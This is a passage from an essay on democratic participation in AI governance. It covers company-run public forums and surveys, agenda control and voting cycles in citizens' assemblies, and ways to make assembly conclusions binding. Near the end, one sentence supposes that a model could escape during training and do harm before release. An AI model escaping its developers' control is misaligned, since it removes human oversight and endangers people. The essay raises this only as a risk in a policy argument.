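Meta then held forums on AI. In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed what principles should guide how generative AI deals with users. A year later, participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed how AI agents should interact with people and how far the agents should act on their own initiative. Landemore says more than 1,000 people took part in that forum, but Meta counted 887. In November 2025, Meta held another forum on AI wearables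 such as smart glasses. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that participants weighed what they would get in return for sharing their data and considered who should decide where people may use the glasses.

Meta says its metaverse forum played a direct role in one product change, the decision to offer "mute assist", a tool that detects speech automatically in public virtual spaces. It has been much less specific about the effects of its AI forums. *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) says only that Meta's teams were reviewing the findings because they "can help plan for future work".

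Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* promised that Meta would publish more about how it acted on the second AI forum's results, and that the lab would hold calls with people from every forum since 2022 to tell them what had happened to their input. Yet Meta's overview, updated in March 2026, still gives mute assist as the only concrete example of how it acted on forum results. Meta says the forums address long-term questions, so their results may influence many decisions over several years. That may be true, but outsiders would find such diffuse influence almost impossible to check.

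Some of the best evidence of the forums' limits comes from Alice Siu, the associate director of the Stanford lab. Her *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025) cites press reports about Meta's internal AI guidelines as a reminder that a small group still writes such rules in private. By then Meta had been holding forums with her lab for about three years. Siu still strongly supports the forums, but concludes that "voluntary experiments aren't enough" and wants governments to give companies incentives to deliberate with the public.

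### A forum shared by six companies

In November 2025 the Stanford lab also ran a joint forum on AI agents for Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not involved. The forum was another deliberative poll, with 503 participants from India and the United States. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, academics and non-profits, including the Collective Intelligence Project, checked the briefing materials for balance.

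Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants were happy for agents to take on repetitive or low-risk tasks but wary of using them for complex medical or financial ones. They became more open to these if the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action. They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and preferred agents that asked about their cultural norms to agents that guessed them from their location or language.

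A shared forum has an advantage over one run by a single company. If participants ask for a safeguard that slows a product down, a company that adopts it alone may lose customers, whereas six companies could adopt it together. Neither Stanford nor Meta reports that the companies agreed to do so. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said the results underlined the importance of the company's existing focus on security, privacy and safeguards. Stanford announced a second forum for 2026, with more companies.

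The Collective Intelligence Project has also asked about agents in Global Dialogues, its series of international consultations. Its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* announced a round on what people around the world want from AI agents, to accompany the Stanford forum. The group argues in *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* that laboratories alone shouldn't decide how these systems evolve. As a non-profit, it has no product of its own to protect or change. This should make its questions more independent than a developer's, but it also means that its results have an effect only if a developer or government acts on them.

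### Interviews with 81,000 users, and a constitution written by staff

Anthropic is the clearest example of the gap between asking people for their views and using their answers. In December 2025 the company invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview about AI. A version of Claude conducted the interviews, using a set list of questions and follow-ups based on the replies. In one week, 80,508 people from 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Other Claude-based tools then sorted the answers by theme for a small team of researchers.

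According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 19% of respondents mainly wanted AI to help them do better work, and 14% wanted it to help them grow as people. Respondents' most common worries were unreliable answers (27%), jobs and the economy (22%) and the loss of human autonomy (22%). Overall, 67% felt positive about AI.

The participants were volunteers who already used Claude, about 23,000 of them in North America and about 2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa. Anthropic acknowledges that these users had found AI useful enough to keep using it, and that the interviewer asked about their hopes before their fears. The interviews record many users' views in their own words, but they are not evidence of what other people think.

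At around the same time, Anthropic also commissioned a survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, including people who never use AI. Anthropic (2026) reports that only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. The figure was 20% each for the federal government and international bodies, and 43% for independent experts. People who used AI every day both at work and at home were more trusting, and markedly less inclined to want a slowdown. A consultation that reaches only a chatbot's users would therefore tend to understate support for slowing down.

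Anthropic published Claude's new constitution on 21 January 2026, after the interviews but eight weeks before it released their results. The company treats the document as the final authority on how it wants Claude to behave, and any other training or instruction should be consistent with it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five Anthropic staff as authors, along with several Claude models and many other contributors, and acknowledges outside reviewers. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted on his blog the same day that two of the fifteen external names were Catholic clergy, one a pastor with a master's degree in computer science and mathematics and the other a bishop with a background in moral theology.

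Staff may have had a good reason to write the new constitution themselves, since a thousand people voting on single sentences could not have written such a text. The 2023 constitution was a list, so a popular statement could be added to it. The new one runs to more than 35,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), about the length of a short book. Much of it explains how Claude should weigh one consideration against another, which the 2023 experiment left to the model.

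A public panel could still have ruled on parts of Claude's constitution. The drafters could have brought it their hardest disagreements, explained the considerations on each side and published its answers next to the final wording. Landemore asks Anthropic to open the next revision to people who live with its consequences. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* makes a more modest proposal, suggesting that Anthropic commit to consulting Amanda Askell, one of the lead authors, and the latest Claude Opus model before any change, and to saying so publicly if it overrules either. That would restrain Anthropic a little, but it would give the model a formal say without giving users one.

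Anthropic says the interviews inform how it builds Claude. The steps it describes are further research, including a study of Claude's effect on users' wellbeing, and work with scientists and non-profits. It does not describe any change to Claude's behaviour or constitution. The interviews may have led to some changes, since Anthropic could have read early results while it was finishing the constitution, but nobody outside the company can trace a sentence of the constitution to an interview.

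### Prototypes, or participation for show?

Landemore reads this record as a series of successful prototypes that nobody has put to use. "What's missing isn't proof of concept", she tells Anthropic. "It's the will to use it." She is largely right about the methods. Huang and colleagues showed that developers can turn public statements into training principles without making a model less capable. Meta and Stanford have held structured discussions across dozens of countries. OpenAI has edited its rulebook using feedback from people on at least four continents.

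In 2023, Democracy Technologies' *Open AI's grant for deliberative processes* raised the worry that companies consult the public to give a democratic appearance to decisions they have already made. Governments were then rushing to regulate AI, and the companies had begun to hold deliberations about their own rules. OpenAI said at the time that its efforts complemented regulation and did not replace it. Governments face the same suspicion. Academic critics argue that Belgium's 2024 panel on AI mainly built support for an EU policy that technology companies had already lobbied to shape.

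That charge holds only if a company uses the consultation to defend a decision. Anthropic can be faulted for not consulting the public on its constitution, but it didn't pretend to have done so. It named staff, reviewers and models as contributors, and didn't claim that the public had approved the text. OpenAI is more open to the charge, because it says a key goal of its study was to increase the legitimacy of how it shapes its models, yet its own reviewers decided which of the public's wishes counted. It does admit that a largely automated process may not confer enough legitimacy.

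The developers' openness is also evidence that these exercises are not all for show. Anthropic and OpenAI released data from their exercises, which lets critics look for statements that the companies left out. Anthropic also published the finding that hardly anyone trusts companies like it, which a firm that only wanted good publicity would probably have withheld.

However, companies often report that public input supports what they were already doing. OpenAI found that people largely agreed with its Model Spec. Anthropic wrote that its interviews had reinforced the importance of work it was already doing, and Cohere responded similarly to the Stanford forum. These companies may have judged public opinion well, but almost anyone would agree that a chatbot should be honest or that an agent should ask before spending money, and a company gives up little by agreeing too.

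A better test is how developers respond when the public wants something that would hurt their business. In Anthropic's survey, 47% of Americans put legal liability for AI companies among the best ways to make sure AI benefits humanity, 44% chose putting safety before growth and 27% chose slowing development for safety. In response, Anthropic cited policy proposals it had announced shortly before, including mandatory safety testing and government power to block dangerous systems. These would impose real costs on Anthropic, but the company had settled on them without the survey, and only lawmakers can enact them.

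The evidence fits Landemore's account better than the cynical one. Developers have built and tested ways of asking the public about AI, and some of the answers have changed products in small ways. The large qualification is that developers have not yet tested a way of giving up control. In each exercise below, the organisers asked about AI's behaviour or use, or about people's hopes and fears, and the company alone decided what to do with the answers.

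| Exercise | Participants | Question | Discussion? | Known effect on products | Last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's metaverse forum, 2022 | More than 6,300 people from 32 countries, recruited by sample | How to deal with bullying and harassment | Yes | Contributed to a muting tool | Meta |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 US adults, matched to the population | What rules a chatbot should follow | No | One principle in Claude 3 | Anthropic |
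| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs grants, 2023 | Ten teams, each with its own participants | How the public could set rules for AI | In some projects | None named | OpenAI |
| Meta's generative AI forums, 2023 and 2024 | 1,545 people in four countries, then 887 in five, recruited by sample | How AI should deal with users | Yes | None named | Meta |
| OpenAI's collective alignment study, 2025 | About 1,000 readers of English in 19 countries | Which replies are best | No | Some edits to the Model Spec | OpenAI |
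| Industry-wide forum, 2025 | 503 people in India and the US, recruited by sample | How people should use AI agents | Yes | None named | Each of the six companies |
| Anthropic's interviews, 2025 | 80,508 volunteers from among Claude's users, in 159 countries | What people want and fear from AI | No | None named | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's US survey, 2025 | 51,993 Americans from a polling firm's online panel | Hopes, fears and who should govern AI | No | None named | Anthropic |

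## Who decides what question is asked and what evidence is heard?

Developers have kept the final say in their public exercises, and they or their partners have usually decided what to ask as well. Political scientists call the power to decide what is considered agenda control. In an assembly, it includes choosing the question, listing the options, picking the experts and briefing texts, setting the order of votes and summarising the result. Anyone who controls these steps can steer the assembly, even if its members are chosen by a fair lottery.

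### Choosing the question

Ostbelgien, the German-speaking region of Belgium, has gone furthest in trying to give this power to citizens. It has about 77,000 inhabitants and its own parliament, which in 2019 created a permanent Citizens' Council of 24 people, drawn by lottery from members of earlier citizens' panels. The council chooses a topic, words the question and convenes a new panel of 25 to 50 residents to answer it. On this basis, Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The Ostbelgien Model* claimed that politicians had no control over the topics.

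Velghe, Bottin and colleagues (2025) report in *The Ostbelgien Model* that at least one topic must now come from the parliament's Bureau, where the parties settle the parliamentary agenda. The reason was that members of parliament wanted advice on matters they were about to decide. That is sensible, because politicians are more likely to use advice they have asked for. But Velghe and colleagues, who follow the model for a Belgian university, warn that parliament's control over the agenda needs watching.

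Paris has had a permanent assembly of 100 residents since 2021. Its first members took up three themes they considered priorities, including the energy renovation of homes, according to Ville de Paris' *Livret de suivi des mesures citoyennes* (2025). The next group had less freedom in choosing the subject of its citizen bill, which could become law. DemocracyNext's *How a permanent Citizens' Assembly in Paris passed a bill into law* reports that the mayor and her executive offered three issues (policing, homelessness and advertising in public spaces), from which members picked homelessness. Members could choose any subject for a separate set of recommendations, which the city could ignore, and they chose the greening of the city.

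### Listing the options

Even when the question is fair, the list of possible answers can be slanted. Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please* describes a deliberative poll on how to reform American democracy. James Fishkin and his colleagues asked liberal and conservative political scientists to compile the proposals, which balanced the list by ideology but not by profession. One of the proposals, Democracy Journal notes, was deliberative polling itself, so participants were judging the organizers' own method.

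A missing option can do more damage than a biased description of the others. Before Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, a deliberative poll asked participants to rank a directly elected president, a president appointed by parliament and keeping the Queen. The referendum offered only the last two. Australians who wanted to elect a president had to choose between a republic they disliked and no republic. The referendum failed, and Australia kept the Queen.

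### Picking the experts and the briefing texts

Ostbelgien's council also has formal control over the evidence. Under the original law, it sets up an advisory committee to prepare the documents and suggests experts, according to Niessen and Reuchamps's *Institutionalising Citizen Deliberation in Parliament* (2020). Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) describes a simpler arrangement, in which the permanent secretary, an employee of the parliament, supplies the information and invites the experts. The model's designers had proposed something similar, with one full-time employee preparing the information and listing the experts (newDemocracy, *Eupen Model*, 2019). Council members serve part-time, so much of this work will probably fall to the secretary even if the law assigns it to the council.

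Controlling the evidence doesn't guarantee the result. In 2016 the government of South Australia asked a citizens' jury of about 350 people under what circumstances, if any, the state could store other countries' nuclear waste. A royal commission had found that the business could earn about $100 billion. The jury heard about 100 witnesses, including industry experts and Aboriginal representatives, and two-thirds of the jurors rejected the idea "under any circumstances". World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal* lists their reasons: they had too little information to say yes, Aboriginal people had not consented, and they doubted the economic case.

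A business leader replied that the subject was too complex for a jury. One juror agreed, according to SBS's *Nuclear dump 'too complex for SA jury'*, though she still thought the verdict reflected how the community felt. Some jurors may therefore have made up their minds before the hearings, and the witnesses may have made little difference. To measure the influence of experts directly, organisers would have to draw two panels from the same pool and give them different witnesses.

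### Ordering the votes

Suppose that an assembly has to recommend one of three policies on frontier AI. "Pause" stops training for a fixed period, "licence" lets approved developers continue under rules, and "race" lets everyone go as fast as they can. The members form three equal groups:

- Cautious members rank the options pause, licence, race.
- Members who want rules, but fear that a pause would hand the lead to a less careful country, rank them licence, race, pause.
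- Members who think that licences would entrench the largest companies rank them race, pause, licence.

Each member ranks the three options consistently, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Two-thirds prefer pause to licence, two-thirds prefer licence to race, and two-thirds prefer race to pause. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. If the chair holds a vote between two options and then puts the winner against the third, the result depends on which two are voted on first.

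| First vote | Winner | Final vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause or licence | Pause | Pause or race | Race |
| Licence or race | Licence | Licence or pause | Pause |
| Race or pause | Race | Race or licence | Licence |

If members vote for the option they prefer, the option left out of the first vote always wins. Members who expect this can vote tactically. If the first vote is between pause and licence, cautious members know that pause would then lose to race, the option they like least, so they can vote for licence, which beats race. The chair now has to predict these tactics, but each of the three orders still produces a different winner.

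Requiring a large majority takes this power away from the chair, but it can also stop the assembly from recommending anything. Ostbelgien's panels aim for consensus and otherwise need four-fifths of the votes. No option in the example could reach that threshold, since each wins by only two to one, so developers would carry on as before. For AI, a high threshold therefore favours whichever policy applies when nobody decides, and at present that is closest to race.

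### Does deliberation prevent such cycles?

Members can escape a cycle without agreeing on an answer, as long as they agree on what they are disagreeing about. The three options can be placed on a line from slow to fast, in the order pause, licence, race. A ranking is "single-peaked" on that line if the person has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it in either direction. The first two groups' rankings are already single-peaked, but the third group's is not, because it puts race first, pause second and the middle option, licence, last.

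If discussion persuaded the third group that a licence was closer to race than a pause was, its ranking would become race, licence, pause. Licence would then beat each rival by two to one, whatever the order of the votes. In general, if the options can be arranged on one line so that every voter ranks them lower the further they are from that voter's favourite in either direction, cycles cannot occur and the middle voter's favourite wins.

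List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, checked whether deliberation has this effect, using 13 issues from nine deliberative polls. Their measure is a simple fraction:

closeness = largest number of members whose rankings fit one line / all members

In the AI example this figure is two-thirds, the lowest value possible with three options and no ties. Most of the polls were about electricity in Texas. Participants in those polls might learn that coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive, and so come to see the three as points on a line from cheapest to cleanest.

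On ten issues that had received little or moderate public attention, closeness rose by an average of 0.134, so roughly 13 more people in every hundred fitted the best line. People's first choices became more alike on only four of the 13 issues, so the rise was not a by-product of growing agreement. Closeness also rose more among participants who finished with above-average knowledge (0.147) than among the others (0.052), which suggests that the more knowledgeable participants were learning and not simply copying the rankings of politicians they liked.

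On the three issues that people already knew well (the British monarchy, the Australian head of state and the airport in New Haven, Connecticut), average closeness to a shared line did not rise. It had plenty of room to, since it started at about 0.75 and could not have been much below 0.67. The better-informed participants moved closer, but the less-informed moved apart and cancelled the gain. After the public quarrels of September 2026, the pace of AI is probably a well-known issue like the monarchy rather than a less familiar one like Texan electricity, at least in the United States. An assembly on it should therefore not rely on discussion to remove cycles. Deliberative polls don't take votes in sequence, so List and colleagues show when the order of votes could matter, but not whether a chair has ever exploited it.

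Ordering the options from slow to fast leaves out the third group's concern about the power of large companies. A briefing that presents the options only as different speeds would make cycles less likely by making that objection harder to state. The simplest protection is for members to rank all the options at once, in secret, and for the assembly to publish the result for every pair. If there is a cycle, readers will see it, and the assembly can report that it has no stable majority.

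### Summarising the result

In Paris, the 40 members who worked on homelessness agreed on 43 recommendations. They then held three drafting sessions with city officials, going through the measures one by one to ask what was possible and how soon. Twenty measures remained in the bill. The assembly's general secretary, Elian Belon, told DemocracyNext that discussions over what to include, merge or discard were occasionally tense.

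This gave officials considerable influence over the text, but the members could still reject it. The full assembly of 100 discussed and amended the bill and approved it unanimously before the city council passed it in July 2024. By contrast, participants in Anthropic's 2023 exercise never voted on the constitution researchers made from their statements. In their essays, Barry and colleagues credit the joint drafting in Paris with more durable policy, although a year was hardly enough time to tell. Claudia Chwalisz, who wrote the essay on Paris, also founded DemocracyNext and helped design the assembly. An independent writer might have said more about the recommendations that disappeared.

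Unanimity also can't show which of the discarded proposals members still wanted. Publishing all 43 proposals, with a reason for each omission, would have shown this. Ostbelgien protects dissenters by attaching minority opinions to a panel's report. Representatives of its council also sit in on parliamentary committees, partly to make sure politicians have understood what the citizens meant.

### How a chatbot should behave, or whether to build it

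When people are asked only how a chatbot should behave, they can make it more polite or more cautious, but they can't say they would rather not have it. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) goes through the stages of building an AI system and identifies points where the people affected could decide together. The first is whether anyone should develop the system for a given use at all, which comes before choices about training data, design and objectives.

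The two questions also require different evidence. People can judge how a chatbot should behave by reading sample replies, as they did for OpenAI. To decide whether a developer should build a more powerful model, they would need evidence on its likely benefits, the chance of disaster and what rival developers would do. A developer risks much less by asking the public about behaviour, because it can change a rule and still sell the product.

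No developer appears to have asked a mini-public whether it should build a system. Meta's forum on AI agents came fairly close, but participants discussed how far agents should act on their own initiative, not whether they should be built. Anthropic's American survey let people choose slower development from a list of measures, but respondents did not deliberate, and Anthropic did not offer to slow down if enough of them chose that option.

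In the 1990s six Texas electric utilities commissioned deliberative polls on how to meet the demand for power. List and colleagues included all of these polls in their analysis. Participants could favour new fossil-fuel plants, new wind and solar plants, or conservation, which means building less. An AI developer could similarly ask people to rank three options: training its next model now, waiting for better safeguards, or spending the money on making existing models safer. The developer would have more to lose than the utilities did, because their customers could not easily switch to a rival. That is a reason for several developers to ask together, as six companies did about AI agents in 2025.

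### Industry experts and the choice of frame

Much of what is known about the most advanced models is known only inside the companies that build them. An assembly would need their staff as witnesses, but they may play down a danger to avoid regulation, or overstate it to win rules that small competitors can't afford to meet. Even honest researchers tend to describe the problems they work on, and assembly members may mistake these for the whole subject.

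An assembly depends on such people more for some harms than for others. Austin cites both the companies' own warnings of human extinction and harms that have already arrived, including cyberattacks, damage to mental health and risks to children. Parents, teachers and hospital managers can testify about present harms without a developer's permission. Evidence about catastrophe comes mostly from experiments and forecasts, and developers run many of the experiments.

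The frame also affects which options look relevant. A panel on chatbots and children will probably discuss age checks and legal liability, and might never think of a pause in AI development. A panel on extinction risk from AI would consider a pause at once, but might treat children's safety as a distraction. The two panels could give a government quite different advice even if neither is wrong about its own subject.

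Public support for slowing AI development might depend on how the question is worded. Austin cites a poll in which 86% of Americans would support independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". In Anthropic's survey, only 27% put slowing development among the best ways to make AI benefit humanity. Different pollsters asked different people, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of wording alone. But an organiser could make slower development look popular or marginal by including just one of these figures in a briefing text.

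A better question would name the decision without specifying which harms to consider, such as "Under what conditions, if any, should developers train more capable models?" Members could then hear about both catastrophic and present harms before deciding how to weigh them. A global assembly has particular reason to frame the question this way, because people in different countries may fear quite different things.

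### Safeguards for the agenda

A standing council like Ostbelgien's is the most promising way to keep companies and governments from controlling which question is asked. It could put whether to build an AI system on the agenda even when no company or government wanted to. The council also follows up on panels' recommendations, so a topic can return. Carnegie UK reports that in 2022 a panel proposed a partial ban on smartphones in schools, a later group argued for a total ban, and the total ban took effect in 2025.

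But a council can usually set questions only within the powers of the body that created it. Ostbelgien's council needs the Bureau's permission to go beyond the region's powers, and the question is then debated in terms of principles instead of immediate measures. Paris's assembly has stronger tools. Mehr Demokratie's *Permanent citizens' assembly in Paris* lists among them the right to draft local laws and to put at least one issue a year on its own agenda, but those laws can't go beyond the city's powers. A council attached to Anthropic could ask whether Anthropic should train a model, but not whether its competitors should.

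Follow-up work also limits how often a council can convene panels. Ostbelgien planned one to three panels a year, then settled on five per parliamentary term because staff and council members could not follow up several sets of recommendations at once. An AI council would need far more staff, which would make it more dependent on them.

Open submissions let outsiders propose questions and evidence that organisers have missed. Ostbelgien at first required 100 signatures for each topic the public proposed, but few proposals reached that number and the parliament dropped the rule. A global assembly on AI would more likely get too many submissions, since a company or campaign could use language models to write thousands. Staff should group submissions by argument and ignore how many make the same one.

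Adversarial evidence works more like a trial. Opposing sides choose their own witnesses, check each other's briefing texts and answer each other in front of the members. This makes omissions easier to spot if somebody has identified the right sides. A contest between supporters of fast and slow development would not represent the members in the earlier example who distrust licences because they distrust large companies. Members should therefore be able to call their own witnesses, as the group on homelessness did in Paris.

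Members also need the right to reject the question. South Australia's jurors could do so because the words "if any" allowed them to refuse every version of the plan. If the government had asked only where to put the waste, their refusal would have looked like a failure to do the job. An AI assembly should be free to answer "none of these" or "we don't know enough", and its mandate should state what happens to development in the meantime. Otherwise, a developer could treat an undecided assembly as permission to continue.

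### Who appoints the overseers?

Somebody has to run these safeguards, usually an oversight board that approves the briefing texts and hears complaints. If developers choose and pay the board, it has the weakness that Austin sees in the developers' new standards authority, which has no public regulator above it. Bachmann and colleagues suggest sending questions about the process to a democratic body, such as a deliberative council with expert advisers. Somebody would then have to choose those advisers, which again raises the question of who controls the process.

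In Ostbelgien, final authority over the process rests with the elected parliament. The parliament's secretary general appoints the permanent secretary, the Citizens' Council supervises the permanent secretary's work, and the council and the Bureau must both approve the budget. The arrangement is respectable, but Niessen and Reuchamps, who sat on the group of experts that proposed it, call it a model of citizen participation "conceived without citizen participation".

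A global assembly on AI has no parliament to rely on. The best substitute is probably a rule that no single party can appoint a majority of the board that chooses the question and the evidence. Former assembly members, chosen by lottery, could hold most of the seats, with developers and their critics nominating equal numbers for the rest. Funders should commit their money several years in advance, so that one who dislikes a question can't block the next. The board still wouldn't be neutral, but a developer that wanted to influence its decisions would have to persuade members it had not picked.

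The founders would still have to make the first appointments, because there would be no former members to draw from. Ostbelgien had the same difficulty in 2019. Each of the six political groups in its parliament named one member of the first council, six more came from an earlier citizens' panel, and the other 12 were chosen by lottery from among residents. Under the original rules, a third of the members were replaced every six months, so all the politicians' appointees would be gone within a year and a half.

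## Can the conclusions bind companies and governments?

An assembly could choose its own question, hear excellent evidence and still write a report that nobody acts on. Ostbelgien's parliament has to debate its citizens' recommendations and give reasons for rejecting any of them, but it can reject them all. Most bodies that commission assemblies promise less. An assembly on AI would address companies and governments with billions of dollars or a military advantage at stake, so any promise they made beforehand would need to be hard to withdraw.

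### From advice to final decision

Aviv Ovadya, who founded the AI & Democracy Foundation, and his colleagues have proposed a scale called Democracy Levels. It measures how much of a decision an organisation, such as an AI developer, has handed over to a democratic process. At level 0, the people in charge decide alone. At the lower levels a public process informs their decision, and at higher levels it makes decisions they must carry out. At the top, the process also controls its own agenda and rules, so nobody can cancel it for giving an unwelcome answer. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all stayed near the bottom, because each kept the power to decide what to do with the results of its public exercises.

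An assembly's conclusions can have several degrees of force between these extremes. Each degree needs stronger authorisation than the one above it in the table.

| Effect of the conclusion | Example | What gives it that effect |
|---|---|---|
| The commissioner may use or ignore it | Belgium's 2024 panel on AI | An invitation |
| The commissioner must reply with reasons | Ostbelgien | A rule or a public promise |
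| It goes to a vote of parliament or the public | British Columbia, 2004–05 | A commitment from the government or parliament |
| It takes effect unless an elected body rejects it | US base-closure commissions, whose members were appointed | A statute |
| It settles the matter | Michigan's redistricting commission | A constitution, statute, treaty or company charter |

Michigan's redistricting commission shows that people chosen by lottery can make final decisions on a political question. In 2018, the state's voters approved a constitutional amendment that gave 13 citizens the power to draw electoral districts. The state picks them at random from applicants, and their maps become law without a vote in the legislature. But the amendment lists criteria that a map must meet, and courts can enforce them along with federal law. In 2023, federal judges threw out 13 districts in the Detroit area.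 No comparable criteria exist for deciding whether to pause AI development, so judges would have little to check an assembly's decision against.

### British Columbia, Ireland and France

In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia asked an assembly of 160 residents and a chair whether to change how it elects its legislature. The government promised in advance to put any change the assembly recommended to a referendum, in the assembly's own terms. After almost a year of work, the members voted 146 to 7 for a system in which voters rank the candidates.

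The government had also required the proposal to win 60% of the referendum vote across the province and a majority in at least 48 of its 79 districts. In May 2005 it won a majority in 77 districts but only 57.7% of the vote, so it failed. A second referendum four years later drew about 39% support. The assembly had unusual power over what went on the ballot, but the government kept some control over the outcome by choosing the threshold.

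Ireland's assembly on abortion was promised less but had a much greater effect. In April 2017, 64% of the members who voted recommended allowing abortion for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. A parliamentary committee studied the report and settled on a limit of 12 weeks. In May 2018, 66.4% of voters agreed to remove the constitution's near-total ban, and parliament legalised abortion by the end of the year. The assembly's conclusions were never legally binding. They had an effect because politicians took them up and voters approved the constitutional change.

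Ireland later used the same procedure for gender equality, but voters rejected the proposed amendments. The assembly recommended changes to what the constitution says about families and care. The government put its own wording to voters in March 2024, and 67.7% voted against the family amendment and 73.9% against the care amendment. Some people who wanted stronger support for carers opposed the government's version because it promised too little, so it is unclear how voters would have responded to the assembly's own proposals.

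France's president, Emmanuel Macron, made a bolder promise to the 150 members of his Citizens' Convention on Climate, which began work in October 2019. He said he would send their proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or put them directly into regulations. When the members submitted 149 proposals, he immediately rejected three, including a tax on dividends and a lower motorway speed limit, and the government rewrote many others. The members met again in February 2021 and rated the government's treatment of their proposals 3.3 out of 10 on average.

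Ministers have claimed that they at least partly carried out more than 100 of the proposals, while the news site Reporterre counted only about a tenth as adopted unchanged. The gap arises largely because ministers can count a diluted measure as a success even if convention members reasonably see it as a failure. For example, the convention wanted to end domestic flights on routes where a train takes less than four hours, but Parliament set the limit at two and a half hours, which affected only a handful of routes.

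An assembly on AI would run into the same problem. If it recommended independent safety tests before every large training run, a government could endorse voluntary tests and report that it had accepted the recommendation. Members could make this harder by writing down what would count as carrying out each proposal. They could also meet again after a year to judge the result, as the French members did, although their low marks did not oblige Macron to act.

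### Facebook's votes

Companies have also made binding promises to the public. In 2009, after a row over its terms of service, Facebook said users could vote on changes to its main policies if a proposed change attracted more than 7,000 comments. The result would be binding if more than 30% of active users voted, and advisory otherwise.

Facebook then had about 200 million users, so a binding vote needed about 60 million people. About 666,000 voted in the first one, and roughly three-quarters supported the new terms, which the company adopted. In June 2012 about 87% of some 343,000 voters opposed a set of changes, and Facebook made the changes anyway. That November it proposed abolishing the votes. About 669,000 people voted on the company's plans in December, and 88% opposed them. By then Facebook had a billion users, so a binding vote needed around 300 million people, and the company ended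 the system.

A turnout rule serves the reasonable purpose of stopping a small, determined group from deciding for everyone else. But Facebook's rule in effect treated every user who didn't vote as willing to let the company decide. If 29% of users had voted, all of them against a change, the result still would not have been binding. A panel chosen by lottery avoids this problem because organisers can make sure nearly all its members vote.

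But a better threshold would not have protected the votes from abolition, because Facebook had created the system and could end it whenever turnout was low, as it always was. An AI developer that promises to obey an assembly could likewise revoke the promise unless it gave up the power to do so.

### What a company can promise

OpenAI tried to put some decisions beyond its investors' control by setting up its commercial company under a board whose duty was to humanity. According to a 2024 article from Democracy Without Borders, Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas suggested that a global citizens' assembly could replace or join the board's appointed members.

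The recent history of OpenAI's board should make supporters of this idea cautious. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and within five days he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. An assembly that ordered OpenAI to stop a training run would have to withstand similar pressure from staff and investors. Key employees could also take their knowledge to a competitor.

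Another question is where the assembly's authority would come from. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) accepts that Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body the company set up to review its decisions on users' posts, can make those decisions less arbitrary. But he argues that such a body can justify only how a company uses its power, not why it should have so much. A board chosen by lottery at OpenAI would have a closer link to the public than a panel of appointed experts, but the company would still have decided to create it.

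A company could at least make the arrangement durable by giving an independent trust a special share with the power to veto any change to the assembly's powers. Investors would probably want a discount for accepting this, so the best time to do it is before the company raises its next few billion dollars.

### Buying compliance with public contracts

Frazier wants to use US federal contracts to influence developers, by reserving them for models that follow one of the three constitutions his citizens' council would choose. The choices would stand for two years, after which a new council could keep, amend or replace them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, would analyse the candidate constitutions. It could also recall the council if AI advances made one of the chosen constitutions inadequate.

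No developer would have to comply. Frazier expects that few would give up the government's business, and that large firms and other customers would come to prefer models that met the same standard. This is plausible for a dull but useful standard, since a company would rather maintain one model than several. But Frazier would also let developers sell models trained to different standards. If a constitution made a model less attractive to ordinary customers, a developer could sell the approved version to the government and a different one to everyone else.

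The plan therefore suits decisions about how a model behaves better than decisions about how fast AI is developed. A government can refuse to buy a model that helps with cyberattacks, but that doesn't stop the developer from training it, and the model could escape during training and do harm before it was ever for sale. CAISI would also help write the members' training materials and tell them how each constitution performs in practice, so the council's independence would depend heavily on an agency that answers to the president.

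### Statute and treaty

A statute could cover developers whether or not they wanted public contracts. According to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast discussion of Amodei's September appeal, none of the proposed arrangements for slowing down would survive without legislation. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which proposes American rules, defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified level of capability are developed in a given jurisdiction. A parliament could ask an assembly how cautious such a limit should be and write the answer into law.

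In the United States, an assembly would probably have difficulty issuing such rules itself. The Constitution requires people who exercise significant federal authority to be officers, and the methods it specifies for appointing them do not include a lottery. Congress could instead have an assembly recommend a limit and an agency adopt it, but unless the agency had to follow the recommendation or explain why it did not, the assembly would only be giving advice.

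States have acted faster than Congress, and some have begun to consult citizens on AI. Rose lists panels in Utah and an assembly in Snohomish, in Washington state. But a draft bill from a Republican and a Democratic member of Congress would override state law on frontier model safety and catastrophic risk, according to Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026). If it passed, a state citizens' assembly could still shape rules on chatbots for children but not on the training of frontier models.

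Even a national law has limited effect on models that anyone can download and run. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, told the same panel that "no one knows how to deal with distributed open weight models". A later assembly could tighten a limit on training, but nobody could recall the copies already in circulation.

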